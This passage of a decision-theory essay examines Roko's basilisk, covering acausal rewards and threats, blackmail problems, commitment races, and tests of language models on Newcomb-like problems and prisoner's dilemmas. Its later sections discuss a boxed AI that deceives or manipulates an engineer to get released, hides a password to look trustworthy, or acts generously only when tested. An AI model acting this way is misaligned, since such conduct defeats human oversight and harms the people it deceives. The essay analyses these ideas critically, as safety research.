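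*Pragmatic FDT* sets aside the question of when two processes are really the same. Its agent starts with the action CDT recommends. She then looks for something in the world whose behavior matches her own decisions once she relabels the inputs and outputs, and she tests the match much as a programmer checks that two programs do the same job. She estimates how likely the match is to be real, and she departs from CDT only if doing so is worth more on average. The two calculators match once she relabels the minus sign, and she needs to know nothing deeper about them. She also accepts a sudden reversal in her choice somewhere between crude and sophisticated predictors, because that is where she starts to gain by departing from CDT.

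We can add this kind of doubt to the reward inequality. Let *r* be the AI's probability that its helpers' choices are linked to its own. A policy of rewarding raises the chance of help from *q* to *p* if the link is real and leaves it at *q* otherwise, so the average chance is *q* + *r*(*p* − *q*). Suppose *q* is 0.10 and *p* is 0.20, and keep *B* at 100 and *c* at 1. The average chance must exceed about 0.101, so *r* need only be a little over 1%. On this approach, doubt about the link lowers the value of rewarding people but does not necessarily eliminate it.

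Other results in the same essay make a reward look less likely. The essay's agent usually takes both boxes when she plays Newcomb's game against a shrewd human who relies on gut feeling, because such a person cannot predict her well enough to make one-boxing worthwhile. And if she can tell whether she is in a simulation, her best policy is to take one box in the simulation and both in reality. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might likewise be generous in every test and keep everything afterward. If its helpers could not detect the difference, *p* would equal *q* for its real policy, and it would have no acausal reason to reward them.

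### If the critics are right

Even if the critics are right, it can still be good to be the kind of agent that pays. MacAskill, himself one of the critics, suggests applying CDT to characters and rules as well as to acts, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, paying the driver is the wrong act, but a character that would lead someone to pay her can still be the right one to have. Schwarz would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to other people. A hitchhiker who hated to cheat his rescuer would pay her even if he didn't follow FDT, and the driver could see that he would.

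The critics reject premise 1 as a claim about what an agent should choose once it has been helped, but they leave room for a weaker claim about what kind of agent to build. Under the weaker claim, the AI's builders are the ones with a reason to reward people. They have an ordinary causal reason to build an AI that will reliably reward its helpers if they can show potential helpers the design and this brings in enough help.

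That covers much less than Roko's argument or its friendly counterpart needs. Suppose a donor gives money ten years before the engineers settle on a design. If the engineers follow CDT, they are in the same position as the agent at the cash machine. They already have her money, and they would gain nothing by making the AI repay her, unless they are grateful or want to impress new donors. She could have relied on a reward only if she had reason to expect one of those motives.

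*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes a compromise that has a similar difficulty. It grants, for the sake of argument, that paying the driver is irrational, but recommends that everyone commit now to doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. A hitchhiker who did this before he entered the desert pays at the cash machine, even though he still thinks paying is irrational. His commitment came before the driver's prediction and helped to cause it. An AI's commitment would come after its earlier helpers had made their predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a follower of CDT who could rewrite her own reasoning would change how she handles future problems of this kind, but would still follow CDT in those already under way. For a newly built AI, any such problem that began with what people did before it existed would already be under way.

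## Whether an advanced AI would reason this way

Premise 2 of Roko's argument is that an advanced AI would reason acausally about people who acted before it existed. An AI that follows CDT would have a reason to rewrite itself, because CDT does badly against predictors. But the successor it would choose would still ignore predictions that people had already made. The premise therefore doesn't follow from a common defense of it, which is that a very capable AI would notice how badly CDT does against predictors and rewrite itself.

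### What a follower of CDT would change about itself

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a hypothetical AI that follows CDT and knows that someone is about to copy it. The AI will then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the AI does nothing before it is copied, both will defect and get 1. If it first rewrites itself so that it will cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the change and both get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it.

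Suppose the AI misses that chance, and each of the two gets another chance to rewrite itself after the copying. Both decline, because each reasons that changing itself will not change the other, and that cooperating earns less than defecting whatever the other does. The AI's goals and the game are the same as before, but the copying has already happened.

In general, an AI following CDT at time *t* will choose a successor that does whatever the AI, at *t*, would have wanted to commit itself to doing. Such a successor cooperates with copies made after *t*, and it leaves the $1,000 behind if the predictor examines it after *t*. But it will always choose badly in problems that began before *t*.

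Whether a predictor can rely on the AI depends on when her information about it was current, which may be well before she acts on it. Suppose the AI rewrites itself in March. An investor who reads the new program in April can rely on the AI to repay her. An investor who pays in April but has read only the old program, in February, can't rely on this, because nothing the AI did in March could change what she had read.

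### The retro-blackmail problem

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem based on this gap. An honest researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original program. She can release a computer virus that would cost her and the AI $150 million each and would stop only if the AI paid her $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI would pay. After she gets the program, but before she decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. She knows this, and uses the original program to predict whether it will.

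To an AI that follows CDT, the version of itself in her prediction is a separate agent whose choice it cannot affect. It compares these losses, in millions of dollars:

| | AI rewrites itself to refuse | AI stays able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted version rewrites itself | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted version does not | 150 | 100 |

If the predicted version rewrites itself to refuse payment, the researcher does not release the virus, and the AI's own choice makes no difference. If the predicted version does not, the researcher releases the virus whatever the AI does, and an AI that has bound itself to refuse loses $50 million more than one that can pay. Rewriting itself therefore never helps the AI and may hurt it, so the AI does not do it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that an AI certain of what the predicted version would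 do might pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

A follower of LDT thinks two of the four cells are impossible. The predicted version reasons the same way and must reach the same decision, so the AI either rewrites itself and loses nothing or stays as it is and loses $100 million. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher leaves it alone.

An AI that follows CDT still pays in retro-blackmail even if it chooses a whole policy before taking its observations into account. The researcher bases her prediction on the original program, which the AI's present policy cannot affect. Choosing a whole policy would be enough if she studied the AI after it had started choosing this way, because its policy would then cause her prediction.

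Premise 2 therefore requires two things of an AI. It must judge policies without first taking its observations into account, and it must treat past predictions of its reasoning as depending on what it decides now. An AI that follows CDT has a reason to give its successor the first habit, but no reason to give it the second.

### What such an AI would do about its past

The people in Roko's argument all acted before the cut-off, because they gave or kept their money before anyone had written the AI's program, and the AI cannot rewrite itself until it is running. If it starts out following CDT, it has no acausal reason to punish those who kept their money or to thank those who gave, though it may still have ordinary reasons to do so.

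The AI has a reason to include a cut-off date when it chooses its successor, because honoring older predictions would use up resources and, by the AI's own standard, gain nothing. The successor inherits that standard, so it has no reason to remove the date, although the date may look arbitrary in an AI that reasons about new predictors much as a follower of LDT would. An AI could get the rewrite wrong, perhaps by adopting LDT wholesale because a rule without a date is simpler to write. But then premise 2 would be true only because the AI had made a mistake by its own standard.

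Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar instability, but here the AI's reason to commit depends on what it has not yet observed. An AI that follows EDT and has not looked up how many people helped to build it could have a reason to commit to rewarding them, because committing might be good news about how many there were. It loses that reason once it has read the records. This exception probably matters little for an AI that learned most of what it knows from human records, since it will have seen much of the evidence before it can commit to anything.

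### Could training get there first?

All of this assumes that the AI starts with CDT, and it might not. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human text and then adjust its behavior with further training, without writing a decision theory into it. Either stage could leave it with habits closer to LDT. An AI that already followed LDT when it became able to rewrite itself would have no reason to introduce a cut-off, because it would think that old predictions still depended on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein observe that agents do not by default change the standard by which they choose, and this applies to agents that follow LDT too.

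A mechanised causal graph helps picture what training changes. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the mechanism behind each event. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because a good predictor's forecasts vary with the rule. A follower of CDT compares options by changing only the decision in this graph, while a follower of FDT changes the rule behind it.

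MacDermott and colleagues say they did this work partly because training influences a system's decision theory, although they do not model training. It would most naturally enter their graph through an arrow into the decision rule. Training would then affect predictions based on the trained system, but not those based on an earlier version. This is the same cut-off date as before, expressed in terms of which nodes the arrows reach. It disappears only in a graph with logical links, where changing the rule also changes the result of the same reasoning wherever it occurs.

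Whether training favors one-boxing depends on what the developers reward. Suppose they train a model on many rounds of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who reads its current program but cannot foresee its random choices. The model takes one box 80% of the time, and she fills the opaque box with the same probability. She cannot tell which rounds will be which, so the box is full equally often whatever the model does. On average:

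- rounds in which it takes one box earn $800,000;
- rounds in which it takes both earn $801,000.

A training method that reinforces whichever choice earned more will slowly teach the model to take both boxes, and the predictor will fill the opaque box less and less often. Such a method treats each choice much as a follower of CDT would. (If she could foresee each individual choice, rounds with one box would earn far more and the same method would teach one-boxing.)

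Now suppose the developers train many models and keep the ones with the highest total earnings. A model that takes one box 80% of the time averages $800,200 a round, while one that does so 20% of the time averages $200,800. Selection among whole models favors the one that takes one box more often, because each model's rule determines how often its box is full. Developers who selected for success at cooperation could unintentionally produce something like LDT in this way.

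But this kind of selection need not favor honoring predictions made before the candidates existed. If the predictor had read only the version from which all the candidates descend, each candidate would find the same boxes, and those that took both would earn $1,000 more. Selection therefore rewards models for honoring predictions only when those predictions differ among the candidates. An AI would honor older predictions too only if the habit spread beyond the cases that produced it. That could happen, since "do what a good predictor would have rewarded" is a simpler rule than one that excludes predictions made before a certain date, and people often apply simple rules in cases where they no longer benefit from them.

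An AI could also learn to reason this way from human text, which includes arguments for LDT and many stories in which keeping one's word is admirable. But a model could learn about the theory without following it, just as many philosophers can explain one-boxing and still take both boxes. And a model that had only picked up the habit of keeping promises might pay the hitchhiker's driver without any acausal reasoning.

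A model might also come close to LDT without any notion of logical links. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT would probably work in place of FDT. An agent using it needs to know only how agents with different policies tend to fare, which a system trained on large amounts of data might learn. This makes premise 2 more plausible than it would be if an AI first had to solve the open problems in FDT.

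### What language models say

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions have an answer that all sides accept, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case. Others concern what the model itself would choose. Researchers can therefore measure a model's understanding of the theories separately from its preference between them. Models that understood the theories better tended to favor EDT more.

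*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation found the same pattern in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also has a section on decision theory. The correlation doesn't show that understanding the theories leads a model to prefer EDT. More capable models may have seen more text by people who favor one-boxing, or may be better at guessing which answer their developers would like.

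The distinction between EDT and the updateless theories matters more for an AI looking back on its helpers, but the dataset has few questions that separate them. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, after excluding some that mixed in other issues. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so the model disagreed with both. Only two separated ordinary EDT from FDT and the updateless version of EDT. One of the 13 resembled the smoking lesion, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up smoking, which Cooper thinks neither FDT nor a refined EDT recommends.

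So a model that scores highly for EDT on this dataset might still keep its $1,000 at the cash machine, as a follower of ordinary EDT would.

### How they act

Kundu and colleagues tested language models' choices rather than their opinions. They had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten responses for each decision. When they ran the game without mentioning similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected essentially every time.

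| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defected at 0%; always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% upward |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defected at every level, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less, reaching zero |
| GPT-4o | mixed the two at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

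The six models in the top row behave roughly in line with a simple calculation. With the payoffs from the copying example, if the other player makes the same choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*b* on average and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is therefore better when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues propose a formal model with the same threshold for their prisoner's dilemma.

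The models' written reasoning mostly fits this account. Kundu and colleagues had another language model search it for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important throughout, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect, so it defected, as a follower of CDT would.

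Other results make it doubtful that the models were tracking a real link between the two choices. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a later round, the researchers tested five of the models and named the source of the score, which for some games was a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score provides no information about what the other player will do. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Once the researchers named a source, Claude Haiku began to cooperate more as similarity rose, with high rates of cooperation when similarity was 60% or above.

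An agent with an acausal reason to cooperate should care a lot about how the similarity score was produced. If the score is random, sensitivity is zero, and cooperating gives something away for nothing. Some of these models seem to respond to merely being told that they are similar, which Kundu and colleagues compare to people being more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday. Newer or larger models may be more discerning, since several of the nine are small, inexpensive versions of their developers' systems.

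Opus 4.7 leaned toward EDT in its answers to questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at 100% similarity in games. Because these are different models, the two results don't show that Claude models act differently from how they say they would. To test that, researchers would have to give the same model both the questions and the games.

Even reliable cooperation in this game would leave premise 2 open, because followers of EDT and LDT both cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice. To distinguish the two theories, experimenters would have to tell the model that another agent had already helped it after predicting its behavior, and then let it decide whether to give something up in return. They would also need to rule out other reasons for generosity, such as gratitude or good manners. They could do this by telling the model in some games that the helper had predicted its choice,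 and in others that the helper had decided by tossing a coin. Only a model that gave something up more often in the prediction games would show any sign of the reasoning that Roko attributed to his AI.

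## Why a threat is not the mirror image of a promise

Premise 3 of Roko's argument is that threats work. An AI could reason acausally about its past and follow through on any policy, yet still have no use for threats if people ignored them.

Promises and threats both make helping more attractive than not helping, but an agent has to spend resources on everyone who helps if it makes a promise, and on everyone who doesn't if it makes a threat.

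### What a threat costs

As with rewards, let *B* be what one person's help is worth to the later agent, and let *q* be the chance that she helps with no incentive. Let *t* be the chance that she helps under the threat, and let each punishment cost the agent *k*. The agent punishes everyone who doesn't help. For each person:

- a policy of threatening is worth *tB* − (1 − *t*)*k* on average;
- a policy of leaving people alone is worth *qB*.

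Threatening is the better policy when

(*t* − *q*)*B* > (1 − *t*)*k*.

With *B* = 100, *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.10, the threat is worth making only if *t* exceeds about 0.109. Out of 1,000 people, 100 would help anyway, so the threat has to bring in at least nine more. With nine more, the agent gains 900 and loses 891 by punishing everyone else. With only eight more, it gains 800 and loses 892. With the same loss of 1 per person rewarded, a promise is worth making if it brings in two more.

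If people ignore the threat, *t* equals *q*. The agent then punishes 900 people out of 1,000, so it loses an average of 0.9 per person and gains nothing. If everyone ignored a promise, the agent would lose an average of 0.1 per person, because it would reward only the 100 who were going to help anyway.

| Cost of each reward or punishment | Chance of helping must exceed, with a promise | Chance of helping must exceed, with a threat |
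|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.182 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 90 | 1.000 (impossible) | 0.526 |

The bottom row shows why threats are tempting. A promise costs the most when everyone responds to it, but a threat costs nothing if everyone obeys. Bob never had to spend his $100 on hurting Alice. An agent that expects nearly everyone to give in can therefore threaten punishments that would be ruinously expensive to carry out.

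Roko expected many donors to fall short, so his AI would have to punish many people. That would take more resources, but it doesn't refute premise 3. The premise would fail if people didn't respond to the threat, because when *t* equals *q* the threat leaves the AI worse off however small *k* is. The threat could even make *t* lower than *q* if it turned supporters into opponents.

### Mechanical blackmail

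Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program after she starts it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

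A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted this. Either victim would have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse.

A follower of FDT would refuse to pay even with the letter in her hand, because a blackmailer who foresees that policy does not send the letter. If her policy were to pay, she would get the letter and lose $1,000.

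The threat inequality gives the same result from the blackmailer's side. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, and nobody would send her money unprompted. She therefore needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before she starts the program.

Now suppose the blackmailer makes mistakes, and threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A refuser loses $900 on average and a payer still loses $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. She refuses even after receiving a letter sent by mistake, when she is about to lose a million dollars to save a thousand. Above an error rate of 0.1%, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which is probably a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser loses only $110 on average.) Schwarz's objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that a person who is already facing blackmail can't escape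 it by refusing, applies here with a much larger sum at stake.

We can turn this into a general condition. Suppose an agent threatens people who would pay with probability *a* and people who would refuse with probability *b*. Paying costs a victim *D*, and the punishment costs her *L*. A payer loses *aD* on average and a refuser loses *bL*, so refusing is the better policy when

*b*/*a* < *D*/*L*.

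In mechanical blackmail, refusers are better off than payers only if they face the threat less than a thousandth as often. In Roko's case the threshold is far lower because the punishment is so terrible. If the punishment is a million times as bad as making the donation, refusers are better off only if they face the threat less than a millionth as often as payers do. So a follower of FDT refuses when refusing prevents enough threats, rather than on principle, and she may do better to pay when the agent threatens everyone alike.

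Refusing also doesn't protect people if the agent can't identify those who would refuse under any threat. Suppose the threat raises the number of helpers from 100 to 120 in 1,000. The agent gains 2,000 units of value from the extra helpers and loses 880 by punishing everyone else, many of whom no threat could have moved. It would rather spare those people, but it would have to know who they are. Records of who helped aren't enough, because someone who refused might have been immovable or close to giving in.

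Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss XOR blackmail, a case in which the sender threatens nobody. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter only if there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on getting it, or there are termites and she won't pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT don't pay, since paying has no effect on whether there are termites. A person who follows EDT can therefore lose money to someone who has no power to harm her. A donor could make the same mistake if she gave money mainly because giving seemed a good sign about the future.

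### A policy of refusing

In a comment under Roko's post, Yudkowsky called it obvious that one should take part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, but admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it can always behave like one. Nobody gains by threatening a rock. An agent therefore benefits from being able to respond to offers that leave both sides better off, but not to threats. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions.

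That exception is large. Nobody gains by threatening a rock, which can't respond, but someone who has resolved to smash everything that doesn't comply will smash the rock too. The argument shows that the threatener gains nothing from this particular victim, but it doesn't show that the victim is safe.

### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats and still accept offers, an agent has to tell them apart by the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the threat or offer. The wording doesn't help, because "I will give you $10 if you help" and "I will withhold $10 unless you help" can describe the same policy.

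Suppose an AI gives 100 units of something valuable to each of 500 people who helped it and 60 to each of 500 who did not. Compared with an equal split of 80 each, it has rewarded the helpers and punished the rest. Compared with a world without the AI, where everyone would have had 50, it has been generous to all of them. Neither baseline is obviously the right one. Choosing between them is hardest when the AI controls nearly everything people have, because even leaving things alone would be a decision about what they get.

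*Semi open thread blackmail*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a more everyday example. One agent agrees to make a car for another for £100. The contract doesn't mention the color, because the buyer much prefers black, and black paint costs £1 while green costs £150. The maker then demands another £50 for not painting the car green. He would lose money on a green car, so the demand looks like a threat. But he never promised black, and he could describe the £50 as the price of an extra.

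One reasonable test for a threat is whether the agent would still do the harmful thing if it could influence nobody. A bank would repossess a house to get its money back even if no borrower ever heard of it, so a homeowner with a policy of ignoring the bank's letters loses the house. The car maker would not use green paint if it influenced nobody, since he has no other reason to. Roko's AI would not torture donors either, because torture is useful to it only as a way to influence them. Disputes about baselines therefore do little to support the basilisk argument. They matter more for an AI that merely gives less to those who didn't help.

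The test has a gap, though. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder or an animal too simple to model her. If people give way to things that can't respond to them, agents have a reason to seem unable to respond.

*Ultimatum Game*, an article on how followers of different decision theories would bargain, treats an unfair outcome differently if someone designed it. A farmer should not turn down a harvest because the field yielded an unfairly small amount of grain. But if somebody built a robot to insist on an unfair share, giving in to it rewards whoever built it. So the victim needs to know how her opponent came to behave as it does. An AI that hurts non-donors is making a threat if it adopted that behavior to extract donations. If its training happened to leave it vindictive, it is like the field, because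 nobody's refusal would have prevented the behavior.

### Committing first

A policy of refusing to give in deters only an agent that considers the policy before deciding whether to threaten. *The "Commitment Races" problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), discusses agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier malice produced their present options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any threat they believe unless they worry about their reputation.

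In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, both crash. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AIs could have a similar incentive to make binding commitments as early as possible, before they have learned enough to do so wisely.

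An agent commits early, in the sense used here, if the other agent learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which comes first in time. A woman who works out what a future AI would do to her, and only then decides whether to donate, has let the AI go first, even though it won't exist for decades. She would have gone first if she had resolved to ignore all such threats before thinking about any particular AI. An AI that studied people like her before settling on a policy would then gain nothing by threatening her, though one that settled on a policy of punishment without studying them would punish her anyway.

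Committing to resist only bullies doesn't remove the danger. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but use different standard formulas for a fair deal. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI insists on the formula that favors it, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war although neither set out to exploit the other.

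Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they may not be among AIs. He says an AI could bind itself more firmly than a person can, just by altering its code, and its commitments would be easier to believe. Some AIs would also be hard to retaliate against, or would have little reason to worry about their reputation. He is tentative about all this and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He had once resolved to reason updatelessly from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to this.

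### A demand for six dollars

Yudkowsky doubts that sane agents would race like this, and uses the ultimatum game to explain why. A proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who follows CDT or EDT accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers only $1.

Suppose instead that the responder thinks $5 each is fair. She could turn down anything less, but then an honest disagreement about fairness would cost both of them everything. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If he demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and he gets just under $5 on average. For larger demands she uses 5/7, 5/8 and 5/9:

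| Proposer demands | Responder accepts, just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

*Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the rule and adds that the responder isn't trying to destroy all the proposer's gains in retaliation, because an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

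The rule also removes the advantage of committing first, because the responder's chance of accepting depends on the size of the demand and not on how early or firmly the proposer made it. It would make the conflict between Kokotajlo's two AIs less damaging. The second AI would accept the first's demand for 67 about three times in four, which leaves the first with just under 50 on average. If a failed deal only left both with nothing, they would lose a quarter of the value on average instead of fighting a war.

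People in experiments behave a little like this. *Ultimatum Game* reports that 85% of proposers offer at least $4, and that responders nearly always accept $5 and reject offers more often as they get smaller. Responders are harsher than Yudkowsky's rule requires. They are also far more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more, so they seem to care whether the proposer chose to be unfair. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because rejecting $2 costs a person only $2, and someone who does that might still give in to a threat of torture.

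The same idea applies to threats. A very small chance of refusal is enough to make the mechanical blackmailer's threat unprofitable, because refusal is so expensive for her. She breaks even if her victim pays about 99.9% of the time. If the victim chooses at random and pays 99.8% of the time, the blackmailer gains $998 on average from the payments and loses $2,000 from the refusals. If the letter comes by mistake, this victim loses about $3,000 on average, while someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000.

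An AI that loses little by punishing leaves much less room for compromise. With *B* = 100 and *k* = 1, someone who would not otherwise help must keep her probability of giving in below 1 in 101 to make the threat unprofitable. She has to refuse about 99% of the time, and if she is wrong about the AI, she will probably be punished. The rule is therefore harsher on people in the position of Roko's donors than on victims whose blackmailers have a lot to lose.

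Yudkowsky's rule also leaves open where the idea of a fair split comes from. An opponent could commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, and the race to commit first would then continue over standards of fairness. Yudkowsky would presumably treat that as one more unfair demand, but his opponent could say the same about him. The rule also wastes part of what there is to divide whenever the two sides disagree. According to *Ultimatum Game*, he accepted this because Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid waste and give people no reason to lie about what they want.

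### What nobody has proved

No one has proved that agents who follow LDT are immune to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares write that followers of FDT resist extortion, but they support this with worked examples rather than a proof. They also say they don't yet know whether FDT is the best decision theory, or even what "best" would mean formally. According to *Ultimatum Game*, when two followers of LDT bargain, each would like to have committed first, and nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles.

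LDT can also make an agent better at extortion. In an ultimatum game over $10, suppose the proposer follows CDT and can predict the responder. A responder who follows an updateless form of LDT rejects anything below $9, and so gets $9. Whether LDT makes the world safer from threats depends on who else follows it, and in Roko's story the AI follows it but most people don't.

Later attempts have not settled whether threats fail. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that an agent could resist acausal influence by committing itself before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, published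 a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would have been without them, however the bargaining would have gone. They could limit the damage when a threat fails, but would not show that threats do fail.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. This view seems right for AIs bargaining with each other. But Roko's donors were ordinary people, so a proof about followers of logical decision theory (LDT) would not have covered them, and some might well have paid.

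## What earlier people would have to know about the AI

Some of Roko's donors might well have paid, but their money alone would not have given the AI a reason to punish anyone. Under premise 4, the AI's real policy also has to affect what they do. The test is whether an earlier person would have noticed and acted differently if the AI were going to behave differently but were otherwise the same. If she was only guessing, she would have guessed and acted the same way in either case.

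### The paperclip maker in a box

Nate Soares makes this point with a case much more favorable to bargaining than Roko's. In his example, engineers have built an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It is still confined to a computer, and one engineer can release it. She will do so if it would leave half the universe to people. The AI would prefer half a universe of paperclips to none, so a deal seems possible.

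Soares thinks such an AI would hack or manipulate its way past the engineer. He also thinks that in real life some committee would release it anyway, because a competitor was close behind. If neither happens, the engineer reads the program, fails to understand parts of it, and puts the chance that the AI would share at 50%. Releasing it is then worth a quarter of the universe on average, and she lets it out because that sounds better than what she can expect from the next company's AI.

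Long afterward, the AI considers whether she would have kept it in the box if it were going to take everything. She would not, because many treacherous systems would have looked the same to her, and she would have released any of them on the same reasoning. The AI therefore takes everything and gets twice as many paperclips. Her estimate of 50% was far too high, and her willingness to act on it removed the AI's reason to share.

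Soares compares people like her to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. A follower of LDT who plays a prisoner's dilemma against the rock defects, because the rock cooperates regardless. (She might spare the rock if most of the agents she expected to meet would treat her as she treats rocks, but Soares doubts that the real world is like that.)

The engineer would have to judge the AI well enough that she is more than twice as likely to release it if it would share as if it would cheat. This is because, once released, the AI gets half the universe by sharing and the whole universe by cheating. Suppose she has a 60% chance of releasing it if it would share and a 40% chance if it would cheat. The AI then expects 0.3 of a universe from sharing and 0.4 from cheating, so it cheats. If she could get the second chance below 30% while keeping the first at 60%, it would share.

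Her record with other systems can be misleading. Suppose she examines 100 AIs, of which 50 are honest and would share and 50 are treacherous. Thirty of the treacherous ones contain an obvious giveaway, so she rejects those and releases the other 70. She has released every honest AI and only 20 of the treacherous ones, which looks like good judgment. But an AI that could cheat without showing the giveaway would have been released whether or not it was honest, so it gains nothing by being honest. Soares accepts that people may be better than chance at picking out good AIs, but he doubts that they could tell what one particular AI would do and make their decision depend on it.

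### Being understood and seeming to be

The AI in the box has a reason to make itself easy to understand. If the engineer would release it only after seeing that it would share the universe, letting her see this gets it half. But if it can falsely convince her that it would share, it gets everything, so an AI that can do either will deceive her. A treacherous AI could make the same claims about its intentions as an honest one, and the longer she listens, the more chances it has to manipulate her.

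The AI could even cheat the engineer and remain a reliable partner for others. In one of Soares's examples, the AI hides a password in an obscure part of its program and keeps its bargains only with those who understand the program well enough to find it. Another superintelligence would find the password and could trade safely, but the engineer would miss it and the AI would look mostly trustworthy to her.

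She would also have to check what the AI was going to give. An AI might keep its promise to leave half the universe to people by filling that half with human-shaped piles of paperclips. If its makers had taught it what "good" means by labeling examples, it might have learned to produce whatever people would label good, including things that only look good. And she would need to be sure that no hidden part of the program would later overwrite the commitment.

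Soares argues that someone who could check all this would hardly need the bargain. She would be able to confirm that an AI would do good things for people as its side of a deal, and confirming that an AI would do them unconditionally should be simpler. She could also freeze the paperclip maker until it wrote the program of a second AI, one that she could see would spend 99.9% of the universe on humanity's extrapolated wishes and 0.1% on paperclips. If it declined, she could try a different AI. (AIs that foresaw this tactic might all hold out for more, like a responder in the ultimatum game who turns down an unfair split.)

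This is the weakest step in his argument, and he isn't certain of it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so people might learn to verify a mind before they could design a good one. But if nobody can verify the bargain, the AI has no acausal reason to keep it, whatever else people can build.

The engineer at least has the finished program in front of her. Roko's donors had a blog post.

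### A threat that nobody can check

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky made a similar point about threats. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody alive, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed by a future AI, even if they tried to be. The AI would do best if people believed its threat of torture and it then tortured no one, much as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting against someone who trusts her.

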